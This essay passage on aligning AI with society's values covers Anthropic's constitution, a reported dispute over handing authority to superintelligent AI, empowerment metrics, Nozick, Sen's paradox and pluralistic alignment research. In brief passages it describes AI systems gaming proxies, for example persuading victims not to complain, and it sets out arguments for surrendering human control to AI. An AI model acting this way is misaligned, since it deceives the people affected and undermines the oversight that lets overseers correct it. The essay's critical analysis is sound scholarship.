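The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies on much the same history as Ball does. People who tried to seize power illegitimately have usually needed help from many others, and could fail if enough of those others refused. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such attempts, as a soldier or an official might, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

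On pluralism, Anthropic asks Claude to act in ways that people with very different values could reasonably accept, and to be wary of making the world more uniform, but doesn't expect it to please everybody. This standard is easier to apply to a conversation than to a policy that binds everyone. In the town with the compulsory injection, some residents would find a strict rule unreasonable and some would object to a generous exemption, so Claude would have to judge whose objections were reasonable.

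Anthropic gives human oversight the highest priority. During the current period of AI development, it wants Claude not to undermine people's legitimate efforts to oversee and correct AI systems, even when this conflicts with Claude's own ethical judgment. Claude may object and decline to take part, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape. Anthropic asks for this because training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without anyone noticing. The company expects to allow AI systems more autonomy as trust in them grows, but for now it wants to avoid giving them high-stakes power that people could not take back.

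Anthropic's approach avoids most of the trouble with maximising a score because it doesn't require Claude to push any one quantity as high as possible. It also leaves the question of permanent AI power for later, and that question became public in November.

### The November dispute

On 25 November the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The article, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), cited people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters of this view compare it with self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Likewise, they argue, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control would be irrational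 or even unethical.

Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A company spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

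By then, executives at other companies were publicly supporting human control, though without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

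Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He compared the question to the old argument over autocracy, in which faster decisions would not justify giving up self-government. He thinks AI should not govern a society, but he distinguished this from carrying out a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said automating such tasks would save many lives in some cases, but society might need to slow or stop some uses, such as AI that develops more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

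Amodei also accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his complaint that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". OpenAI could cite its pause in September as a counterexample, and it proposed its limits five days after Amodei's reply. The same day, Amodei published detailed ideas for legislation to slow frontier AI and said that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next models by at least six weeks. The two companies' stated positions are closer than the argument suggested.

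Axios stood by its report, and Amodei's denial does not contradict most of it. He spoke for himself, whereas Mills's sources described what some of his employees believe. But giving up "free will" goes much further than anything Mills attributed to those employees, so Amodei had reason to object to the headline. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replies that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

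Some people outside the companies openly defend handing control to AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose a direction for itself and humanity once people were convinced it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this. She also asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Her questions about democracy and consent would remain even if the AI were perfectly benevolent, because dissenters would still have to live under it.

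Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task works well for a self-driving car. The passenger chooses where to go, legislators set the speed limit, and the car does the rest. The distinction works less well for a system that runs a town's clinics. When there are too few appointments, the task of scheduling them includes deciding who waits, which is a small act of government. Running the economy in Amodei's 2024 essay would involve governing on a large scale.

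A society might also automate thousands of tasks, each for a good reason, and then find that its elected representatives no longer understand enough to overrule the automated systems. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People would still govern only if, besides holding office, they could set the systems' aims, follow what the systems were doing, and stop them.

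### Measuring what a person can do

Everyone in the dispute claims to favour human agency, so it would help to know what maximising it would involve. Information theory offers an exact definition of empowerment, which is one way to make OpenAI's phrase precise. A person's empowerment is the most information that her actions can carry about later states of the world:

E = max I(A; S)

Here A is her action and S is the state of the world some time later. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, or how much an observer would learn about A from seeing only S. The maximum is over all the probability distributions she might use to choose her action.

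In a deterministic world, where each action has one certain result, this equals log₂ of the number of different outcomes Ann can reach. If she can bring about eight outcomes and picks one at random, anyone who sees the result learns which one she picked, which is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of information. Extra actions that lead to the same outcomes add nothing.

Empowerment is lower when the result of an action depends partly on chance. Suppose Ben has two switches, each meant to light a different lamp. If they always work, he has 1 bit of empowerment. If the wrong lamp lights one time in ten, he has about 0.53 bits. If a coin toss decides which lamp lights, he has none, although he can still press either switch. The measure would therefore fall in the case Ball worries about, where elections continue but no longer affect anything, at least if the designer included the government's conduct among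 the outcomes.

This definition is attractive as a social objective for two reasons. An AI system can calculate it without knowing what Ann wants, which mostly avoids the difficulties of asking people about their preferences or predicting them. It also has a natural unit, the bit, which seems to be the same for everybody, whereas Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities leaves open how to compare one person's utility with another's.

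### Ann, Ben and the total

Suppose Ann can reach 8 outcomes and Ben can reach 2. She has 3 bits of empowerment and he has 1, for a total of 4. A new policy would let Ann reach 64 outcomes but leave Ben with 1, so he would have no choice about anything. Ann would then have 6 bits and Ben none. The total would rise to 6, so a system that maximised total empowerment would adopt the policy.

Adding bits is the same as multiplying numbers of outcomes. At first Ann and Ben could produce 16 combinations of outcomes. Under the policy there are 64, but Ann alone chooses among them. Multiplying usually favours equality, because one small number lowers the product. It doesn't protect Ben because nobody's number of outcomes can fall below one, so losing his last choice only halves the product, while Ann's gain multiplies it by eight.

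Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective for AI systems that penalises such inequality. They measure a person's power by her ability to pursue a wide variety of possible goals, allowing for social norms and the limits of human rationality. Their system would combine everyone's power into one measure, giving more weight to gains for people with little power. It would maximise this measure only "softly", favouring actions with higher scores without always insisting on the highest, which reduces the optimisation pressure on a measure that may be wrong. They conclude that such an objective might be safer than one based directly on utility.

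To see the effect of aversion to inequality, let a and b be the numbers of outcomes that Ann and Ben can reach, and let the score be −(1/aᵏ + 1/bᵏ). A larger k means a stronger aversion to inequality, and a score closer to zero is better.

| Outcomes for Ann | Outcomes for Ben | Total bits | Score if k = 1 | Score if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 | −0.625 | −1.745 |
| 64 | 1 | 6 | −1.016 | −1.660 |
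| 4 | 4 | 4 | −0.500 | −1.741 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.58 | −0.583 | −1.767 |

The policy that takes away Ben's last choice is the worst of the four when k is 1 and the best when k is 0.1. When k is 1, Ben's loss lowers the score by 0.5, and no gain for Ann could make up for it because her gain can raise the score by at most 0.125. Under the formula, the policy goes from acceptable to unacceptable when k reaches about 0.4.

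Somebody has to choose k, and Ann may object to a high value as strongly as Ben objects to a low one. With k at 1, the system would cut Ann from eight outcomes to four to give Ben a third outcome. Choosing k requires the same judgment about inequality that separates a utilitarian from someone who cares only about the worst-off, and that judgment can't be derived from information theory.

The designer must also decide which outcomes count as different. If Ann can take any of eight jobs, she has 3 bits. If the designer also counts which of two uniforms she wears, she has 4. The designer therefore controls how many bits everybody has by choosing which outcomes to list, which makes the bit a less neutral unit than it seems. Bits also don't reflect importance. Ann's new outcomes might be flavours of ice cream, while Ben's lost choice might be whether to accept an injection. The designer could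 give important outcomes more weight, but would then need the ranking of values that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

Maximising the number of outcomes a person can reach can work against that person. A woman who marries, has a child or takes religious vows deliberately gives up options, so a system that maximised her future options would have a reason to dissuade her. Designers could tell the system to ignore losses that result from her own free choices, but they would then have to define a free choice. Without that definition, the system could persuade someone to want whatever it preferred, and they could still reach just as many outcomes as before.

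Finally, what Ann can do depends on what Ben does. If the outcomes she can bring about include evicting him, some of her empowerment is power to harm him. Societies usually handle this with rights and laws that forbid certain outcomes, and those depend on judgments about harm that can't be made by counting options.

### Whether capacity is the safer target

Despite these problems, there is a serious argument for aiming at what people can do instead of at any particular result. It starts from the suspicion that people choose goals for society that suit people like themselves, as when a priest wants society to save souls or a revolutionary wants it to serve the workers. One of them may be right, but an institution that has to last for centuries takes a large risk if it depends on its founders having found the correct ethics.

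Asking the population instead is difficult because existing institutions have already shaped what people want, and what people report is not always what they want. For example, raters who compare two chatbot answers tend to prefer the longer and more confident one. Voting theory deals only with how to combine such reports. The real test of an institution is whether people regret it decades later, which its designers cannot observe in advance.

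The argument therefore implies that designers should consider how widely people's wants might vary, not just what a typical person wants. The more those wants vary, the more likely any given prohibition is to rule out something people turn out to value. Designers should then forbid only what they are confident is bad, and aim for something useful whatever people come to want, such as capacity, the ability to achieve one's goals.

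The rest of the argument depends on an unverified conjecture that a wide range of wants calls for few prohibitions. A small calculation suggests that this holds only in some cases. Suppose the loss from forbidding a harmless practice that people come to value is 20 units. If the loss from permitting a harmful practice is 1 unit, designers should forbid a practice only when they are more than 95% sure it is harmful. If that loss could be 1,000 units, they should forbid it once the chance of harm exceeds about 2%. Uncertainty therefore favours permitting diets and hobbies, but not engineered viruses. Ball allows for such cases by accepting collective action against a small number of serious risks.

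The suspicion about authors also applies to those who propose capacity as the goal. OpenAI sells tools that increase what its customers can do, so a goal that counts having more of these tools as progress suits its business. This is a reason for someone other than OpenAI to decide which capacities count and how much inequality in them to accept, though it doesn't make the goal a bad one. Capacity still has an advantage over most goals, because people who have it can use it to challenge whoever chose the goal.

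### Utilitarian aims inside AI companies

In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026), who directs the Center for AI Safety, warns that utilitarians at AI companies hope for a universe full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to get it.

Adding up well-being can lead to that conclusion if happy machines count as much as happy people and could far outnumber them. Suppose someone values a future run by humans at 1, a universe full of blissful machines at 1,000, and a lifeless universe at 0. A gamble with a 1% chance of the machines and a 99% chance of the lifeless universe has an expected value of 10, so she should prefer it to a certain human future. Everyone alive would bear the risk, though hardly any of them share her values.

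Utilitarians can reasonably reply that their own theory favours caution. If the future could last a million years, waiting 50 years to make AI safer loses about 0.005% of it. If the delay lowers the chance of a lifeless universe by one percentage point, the gain is about 200 times the loss. They can add that nobody knows whether AI systems can feel anything. A universe full of machines that felt nothing would be worthless by utilitarian standards, so it would be reckless to risk humanity's future on the assumption that AI systems can be happy.

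This reply is a reason to protect a future with happy minds, though not necessarily human ones. If a utilitarian became convinced that the machines were conscious and happy, she would have much less reason to object to their replacing us. Hendrycks's worry would still apply in that case, and a fixed rule against risking human extinction would protect us better than her calculations.

Critics of Hendrycks can also ask why only humans should count. If some AI systems turn out to have feelings, an objective that measures only human empowerment would give their suffering no weight, just as it gives none to the suffering of farm animals. A person can want to protect conscious machines from cruelty without wanting them to replace humanity, and can still think that nobody has the right to risk other people's lives.

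It is also unclear how many people at AI companies hold the view that Hendrycks attacks. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with more support inside the companies. But people can support a handover without holding that view. A man who builds AI at one of the big labs told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he preferred being ruled by it to everyone dying. He might change his mind if he saw evidence that governments could still slow the technology down, but an argument against utilitarianism would not persuade him.

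## Many communities, many AI systems

A society may be able to do without a shared goal. Hayek thought that shared moral rules mostly limit what people may do and leave them to choose their own ends. The American philosopher Robert Nozick built a political theory on rules of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that a state may do no more than protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts. He thought people could then form whatever communities they liked. Some AI researchers now propose something similar, in which many AI systems serve different people under common rules and none pursues a goal for humanity as a whole.

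### Nozick's imagined worlds

Nozick asks you to imagine the world you would most like to live in, which then comes into existence with you in it. The other inhabitants have the same power, so any who would rather live elsewhere can imagine another world and move there. You can't specify that they adore your world, because then every world would keep its members. *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009), a Thousand Nations blog post, says the argument assumes that people can leave a world and create a new one without any burden.

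A world is stable if no member can imagine another world that she would prefer and believes would last. If the alternative did not have to last, people would keep abandoning decent worlds for ones whose other members would leave at once. Nozick calls a world an "association" if people may leave it. He calls it an "east-berlin" if it forbids some of them to leave, as the study guide SuperSummary explains.

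The freedom to leave limits exploitation. If a man imagines a world in which he is king and everyone else works for him, his subjects will imagine the same world without him and move there. An association also won't keep a member who takes more than she contributes. Suppose Ann would add 30 units to one association's output and 28 to another's. Neither will give her more than she adds, but they will compete for her, so she will end up with between 28 and 30.

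Nozick thinks people differ too much to all settle in the same association. Essential Scholars (2023) quotes his remark that the world he would most prefer "will not be precisely the one you would choose". He challenges readers to describe a single society that would have been best for Moses, Picasso, Gandhi and the baseball player Yogi Berra. The ideal is therefore what the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) calls a meta-utopia, a structure in which people can build and join many different worlds. Nozick also doubts that anybody knows enough to design the best community in advance, so he would let people try many and abandon the failures.

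In the real world, this structure is the minimal state, and communities inside it may be much stricter than the state. A commune can ban private property, and a religious order can demand obedience, as long as members joined freely and can leave. In the town that voted for a yearly injection, residents who want it could form a community that requires it, and the two hundred who refuse could live in one that doesn't. Nobody would have to decide for everyone how much health matters relative to liberty.

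Free exit does not guarantee that communities settle down, though. Suppose Ann would most like to share a house with Ben, Ben with Cat, and Cat with Ann. Each would take their second choice over living alone, but none of them wants all three to live together. If Ann and Ben move in together, Ben will leave her for Cat. Cat will then leave him for Ann, and Ann will leave Cat for Ben, which starts the cycle again. In the thought experiment, Ann could imagine a second Ben, but real communities have to draw on the same people.

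### Sen's liberal paradox

Leaving people free to make their own choices can also produce results that nobody wants. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) considered personal matters, such as the colour of your walls or whether you sleep on your back, where he thought a majority's wishes should not count. He asked for very little liberty, requiring only that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of options that differ just in some personal matter. He also kept Arrow's condition that society should share any preference that everyone holds, called the Pareto principle. Sen proved that no rule for turning people's preferences into society's can always meet both conditions.

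His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. As the economics website Econlib describes their preferences, Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most enjoy making Prude read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
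|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The choice between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it is Prude's own business, so society should prefer that nobody reads it. The choice between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it is Lewd's business, so society should prefer that Lewd reads it. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd. Society therefore prefers nobody to Prude, Prude to Lewd, and Lewd to nobody, which is a cycle.

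*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) notes that the proof needs fewer assumptions than Arrow's theorem, since it does not require independence of irrelevant alternatives. The paper restates the paradox for two people who rate a language model's statements about whether a political party is fascist. This example fits poorly, because a statement that millions of people may read is hardly anyone's private business. Personal assistants are a closer parallel. Prude might accept an uncensored assistant if that kept Lewd from having one, and Lewd might give up his own if that meant Prude had to have one.

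If society ignored nosy preferences, somebody would have to separate them from legitimate ones. A parent who cares what her neighbour's dog does to her children, for example, is not being nosy. Cederborg's suggestion that each person should have a say over which wishes about her count would roughly amount to ignoring nosy preferences, so it has the same problem.

### Rights as limits on the choice

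In Sen's model, a right lets a person fix part of society's ranking. Nozick replied that this misunderstands rights, which remove options before society ranks anything. Prude decides not to read the book, which rules out the option where he reads it. Lewd decides to read it, which rules out the option where nobody reads it. Only one option is left, so no cycle can arise. In cases where several options are left, such as two sites for a new park, people can vote on them.

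This matches how free societies work. A town council never considers what colour each resident's bedroom should be. It doesn't rank the colours and then find that each resident's own taste has won.

But Prude and Lewd still end up with an outcome they both like less than another they could have had. They could sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't, and Nozick's state would enforce it. Prude would then be tempted to skip most of the chapters and Lewd to borrow another copy, so the state would have to watch what both men read. Philosophers have looked for subtler ways to reconcile individual rights with unanimous preferences, but according to Zamora Bonilla, writing on the site Mapping Ignorance, a 2019 paper by Chung proved that the two can still conflict under more sophisticated assumptions.

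The reply also depends on a list of protected matters. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) observes that Sen's idea of liberty is sensible for wallpaper but would be odd for state surveillance, where it would give at least two individuals dictatorial power over some part of the policy. Whether the injection belongs on the list could depend on what it prevents. Refusing an injection that prevents strokes is much like choosing wallpaper, but if it prevents a contagious disease, other people bear part of the risk.

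A limit that nothing can outweigh is also hard to defend in an emergency. Suppose the two hundred refusals would start an epidemic that killed thousands. Nozick left open whether the state may violate rights to prevent a catastrophe. If it may, someone has to decide how many deaths count as a catastrophe, which brings back the weighing that rights were supposed to avoid.

### AI systems for particular roles

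In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply a similar approach to AI. They would align each AI system with standards for its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, who admits being unsure what someone wants, doesn't pretend to know which of two very different careers is better, and refuses to help hurt other people. They reject building one powerful system that estimates everybody's preferences and maximises the total. They think the calculation would be intractable, that no developer would have a reason to build such a system impartially, and that it would concentrate enormous power.

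They argue that developers already do much of this without calling it that. Raters in RLHF usually answer questions such as whether a response is helpful or harmless, not which response they would enjoy most. The difference can matter. Most users might enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted short stories, so adding up their preferences would favour one, but a negotiated standard could give the copyright holders a veto.

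Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider several ways to proceed if negotiators fail to agree. Developers could use the standards that people would accept in a hypothetical negotiation but, as with coherent extrapolated volition, somebody has to predict the result and the people concerned cannot check it. If a system has little effect on outsiders, each group can run its own with little loss. If it could seriously harm outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement is more dangerous, and hope that the parties will at least settle on minimum safety standards. Their approach therefore works best for something like a writing assistant and helps much less with the town's health plan.

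### Planning for permanent disagreement

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still look for agreement on standards. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, expect less agreement. Most of them work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity. They think much AI research assumes that rational people with enough time and information would end up with the same values, and cite coherent extrapolated volition as an example. They call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace with another and still have a consistent geometry.

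Without that axiom, they argue, the task is to manage conflict. AI systems should know more about the setting they work in and keep adjusting to feedback. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, and users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over those norms. A single system that had to suit every setting would be bland in all of them, but with different norms for different settings, a comedy-writing assistant could risk a joke that would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant.

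As evidence that people can live together without agreeing, Leibo and colleagues point to courts, legislatures, traffic laws and habits of compromise. They also include coercion, such as the US government's enforcement of school desegregation after the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*. But this example counts against leaving communities to their own norms. Many white communities wanted to keep segregated schools, and the government had to judge that it should not accommodate this norm.

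Leibo and colleagues also propose not to assume that people will eventually agree on any kind of question, even those most people would call factual, because standards of evidence vary between cultures. Their overall proposal doesn't need to go this far. If a sound trial finds that the injection prevents strokes, a community that rejects the result will have more strokes. The researchers accept that better information can resolve some disagreements.

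### How well plural models represent minorities

A community can shape its AI system only if the underlying model can express more than one outlook. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three ways for a model to do so. Suppose someone asks whether the town should require the injection. An Overton pluralistic model would set out every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable model would answer faithfully from whatever perspective the user specified, such as a libertarian's or a public health officer's. A distributionally pluralistic model would give each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of residents favour compulsion, it would support compulsion in 60% of its answers.

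Each kind of model can fail a small minority. A view that only 1% of people hold may fall outside the Overton window, and a distributional model would express it once in a hundred answers. A steerable model would help only if its designers allowed that perspective and the model had enough information about it to avoid stereotyping it.

Sorensen and colleagues also found signs that ordinary alignment training makes models less representative. They measured the distance between the distributions of a model's answers and people's answers, with zero meaning identical. On opinion questions, the distance between Google's Gemma model and the American public rose from 0.36 before alignment training to 0.52 after it. For Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2, it rose from 0.37 to 0.53. The pattern held in almost every comparison of these now-old models, though GPT-3 moved the other way on a personality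 test.

The measure is also a poor guide to how well a model represents minority views. If 95% of people give one answer to a question and 5% give another, a model that always gives the majority's answer never expresses the minority's view. Yet its distance is at most about 0.16, which is lower than any distance Sorensen and colleagues reported.

Newer work has made plural models easier to build, but there is still little direct evidence that they serve minorities better. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another model to merge their answers. The new method is simpler, but a community with its own model may have more control over how its views are presented.

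A community also needs to check whose values a model is following. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examines models meant to apply the policies of particular organisations. In one area, the models matched an organisation's decisions about equally often, even though they differed greatly in how well they followed its way of deciding. Someone who checked only the decisions might not notice this difference until an unusual case came up.

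Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, raise a more basic doubt. They gave nine leading models three dilemmas, such as whether to stop a chemical leak without the manager's approval. They worded each dilemma in five ways without changing anything morally relevant, and separately varied the stakes. No model followed a coherent policy across all three dilemmas. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points. If a model's behavior under a community's rules depends that much on wording, it hardly matters who wrote the rules.

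Libert and colleagues tested only three dilemmas, and chose ones with no correct answer. Models can be more consistent in other situations. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never traded on inside information in an older test that tempts them to, however the researchers reworded it. But that test was already public, so the models may have learned to recognise it.

### Exit, children and borders

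Someone has to keep communities from becoming what Nozick calls east-berlins, which don't let their members leave, and whoever can do that has power over all of them. In Nozick's framework this is the state. In Leibo and colleagues' version, the company that provides a base model would keep fundamental safety guardrails in place, while developers adapted the model to each community. A few companies would then have a role like that of Nozick's state. Spreading authority among several bodies would help, but they will sometimes give opposite orders, and then one of them must have the final say. For example, a community might not want its AI tutor to discuss contraception when the regulator requires it.

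Leaving a community is also hard outside the thought experiment. Suppose that moving would mean lost wages, a forced house sale and rarely seeing his friends, and that Ben considers this as bad as losing $20,000. His community could then make him worse off by almost that much before he would choose to leave. A $20,000 loss would matter far less to a rich neighbour, so the freedom to leave gives the most protection to the people who least need it. AI translators could make moving easier. But if the community owns the assistant that has learned a person's habits over ten years, that person would have to leave it behind too. And if every community uses the same few base models, moving will not get anyone away from the companies that make them.

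Children don't choose their community. Nozick accepted that someone must make sure they learn about the alternatives, but a community that keeps its children away from the outside world would find even that intolerable. AI makes this problem harder because a community could give every child a patient, knowledgeable tutor that presents the world entirely from the community's point of view. Such a tutor would fully meet the definition of steerable pluralism, but the child might grow up without hearing any serious objection. A tutor that set out a range of reasonable views would protect the child's later choices but weaken the parents' way of life.

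What one community does can also affect others. Leibo and colleagues stress that communities often make claims on outsiders, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, or an indigenous community wants property developers to respect its traditional land rights. People can usually argue or bargain over such cases. Physical dangers are harder to contain. If a hundred communities each had an independent 1% chance of releasing an engineered virus, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them did. Protection against such risks also benefits communities that don't contribute to it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A world of many communities would still need some common rules, and would need to enforce them on communities that never agreed to them.

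### A framework that takes sides

Critics can object that Nozick's framework does have a goal, a world where people live by choice among others who live differently. Some people do not want such a world. A believer who thinks that everyone must worship together cannot get what she wants in any association, because the others may leave. The fanatic in Cederborg's example, who wants heretics punished wherever they live, has the same problem. Nozick admitted that his framework could not satisfy people who want to force one way of life on everyone.

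Nozick also answered the related charge, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, that a minimal state is not neutral because it protects a process in which some people come to own more than others. He replied that this would count against the state only if its rules had no independent justification. A law against burglary is harder on burglars than on anyone else, but that doesn't make it unfair. This is a good reply, but it bases the framework on a moral view about rights rather than on neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes a later book in which he wrote that society should coercively demand only an "ethics of respect", meaning rights against interference. Someone who thinks people also have a right to medical care will disagree but still have to live under his rules.

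Even so, a moral view about rights need not be a social objective. It excludes some outcomes without ranking the rest, so it gives an optimiser nothing to maximise. It is easy to lose this advantage by trying to minimise the total number of rights violations instead. Nozick called this a utilitarianism of rights and distinguished it from never violating rights. A police force that minimised violations might frame an innocent man to stop a riot in which a mob would kill five people. An AI system told to minimise violations would again have a social objective, and probably a proxy for it, such as the number of complaints. It could lower that number by persuading victims not to complain.

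An AI system that treated rights strictly as limits would avoid this, but would soon need further guidance. An ambulance always has some chance of hitting a pedestrian, so somebody has to decide how much risk to other people is acceptable. Somebody also has to decide how much to spend on police, on teaching children about other communities, and on helping poor people move. People who share no other goal would still have to settle these questions together, although the framework leaves far fewer decisions to make collectively, which is a real gain for dissenters.

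### Pluralism washing

Companies could also offer pluralism instead of giving up power. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, including Tan Zhi-Xuan, warns of "pluralism washing" (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It says that technical work on pluralistic alignment does not address deeper problems of bias and power in the AI industry, and can distract from them. For example, a company might let a religious community choose its assistant's tone, holidays and moral outlook, but still decide alone what data to collect from members, what to charge and when to withdraw the service.

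*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) helps explain why better models would not solve this. LaCroix borrows the term "principals" from economics for the people on whose behalf an AI system acts. A system can fail because its objective is wrong, because people cannot see what it is doing, or because it serves some principals at the expense of others. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the rest. In his example of software that predicts crime from biased arrest records, the neighbourhoods that suffer most from its errors are the least able to get them corrected. LaCroix would therefore ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and he thinks institutions must keep answering that question for as long as the system is in use.

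Researchers who work on plural models can reply that they never claimed to redistribute power. Sorensen and colleagues wanted developers to be explicit about whom they align a model to, and critics can hold a company to a published measurement. A user whose values differ from those of a typical American rater is also better off with an assistant that can follow hers, even if she has no say in how the company runs. Bengio and colleagues don't reject the research either. They call disagreement about how AI should behave "fundamentally unsolvable", but they think processes similar to voting could balance different views in ways that people accept.

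The fullest answer to the charge would be to give communities some power over the developer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems, and LaCroix wants affected communities to be able to contest and change decisions. A simple test would be whether a community can make a company do something that costs it money, such as correcting the crime software or letting members take their data to a competitor, rather than only choose among the personalities the company offers.

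## Viatopia and the long reflection

People who cannot agree on a goal for humanity may still agree to put off choosing one. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. In January 2026 MacAskill proposed a broader version, which he calls viatopia.

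### Safety first, then reflection

In Ord's 2020 plan, humanity first lowers the risk of extinction or permanent collapse and keeps it low, then reflects, and only then sets out to fulfil its potential. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a reason for this order from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford. The institute argues that spreading to the stars would be immensely important and irreversible, so it may deserve a very long period of thought beforehand.

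Ord suggested that the long reflection might last centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill perhaps a million. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that ordinary small choices add up within decades to changes that are too hard to reverse. He argues that preventing this for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. He adds that people would get used to a static world of debate, and that if ending it required a broad consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

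EA Forum's *Long reflection* covers another objection, that humanity may have to make some of the big decisions just to become safe. Creating a world authority to inspect every laboratory for engineered viruses, for example, would already settle much about liberty and government. *Long reflection* adds that reducing risk and keeping options open conflict so often that it may make no sense to finish one before starting the other.

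*The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that the people who would do the reflecting have no workable moral theory, are bad at long-term strategy, and do not realise how bad they are. Correcting these flaws could take a long time and might fail.

### A waystation

MacAskill said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI systems would look like. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), he proposes that society aim in the meantime for a viatopia, a state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares it to the education of a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do, and to the high ground that lost travellers climb to see where they are. The long reflection is one possible viatopia.

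Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of the essay, defines viatopia more exactly. It gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways things could go, as judged from today. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 0.5. For example, a society with a 60% chance of a future worth 0.9 and a 40% chance of one worth 0.1 qualifies because its expected value is 0.58, while a pleasant society that is certain to stay at 0.3 does not.

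The formula also includes a society with a 55% chance of the best future and a 45% chance of extinction, which few people would call on track. MacAskill's informal description excludes it, because he asks for very low catastrophic risk. For moral views that do not put numbers on futures, he suggests a definition that fits the idea better, under which a near-best future is very likely and an astronomically bad one very unlikely.

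### Popper's piecemeal engineering

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. One is utopianism, in which people decide what the ideal society is and aim for it. He thinks utopians have a bad record, even apart from the atrocities, because each generation's perfect society has looked dreadful to later ones.

Karl Popper defended the other approach, piecemeal engineering, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that remaking a whole society from a blueprint takes a strong central government run by a few people. Such a government will suppress complaints, and so will not find out what is going wrong. A piecemeal engineer looks for the worst existing evils and reforms one institution at a time. If a new health insurance scheme fails, the damage is limited and people can tell what caused it. Popper also thought that people agree more easily on which evils are intolerable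 than on what would be ideal.

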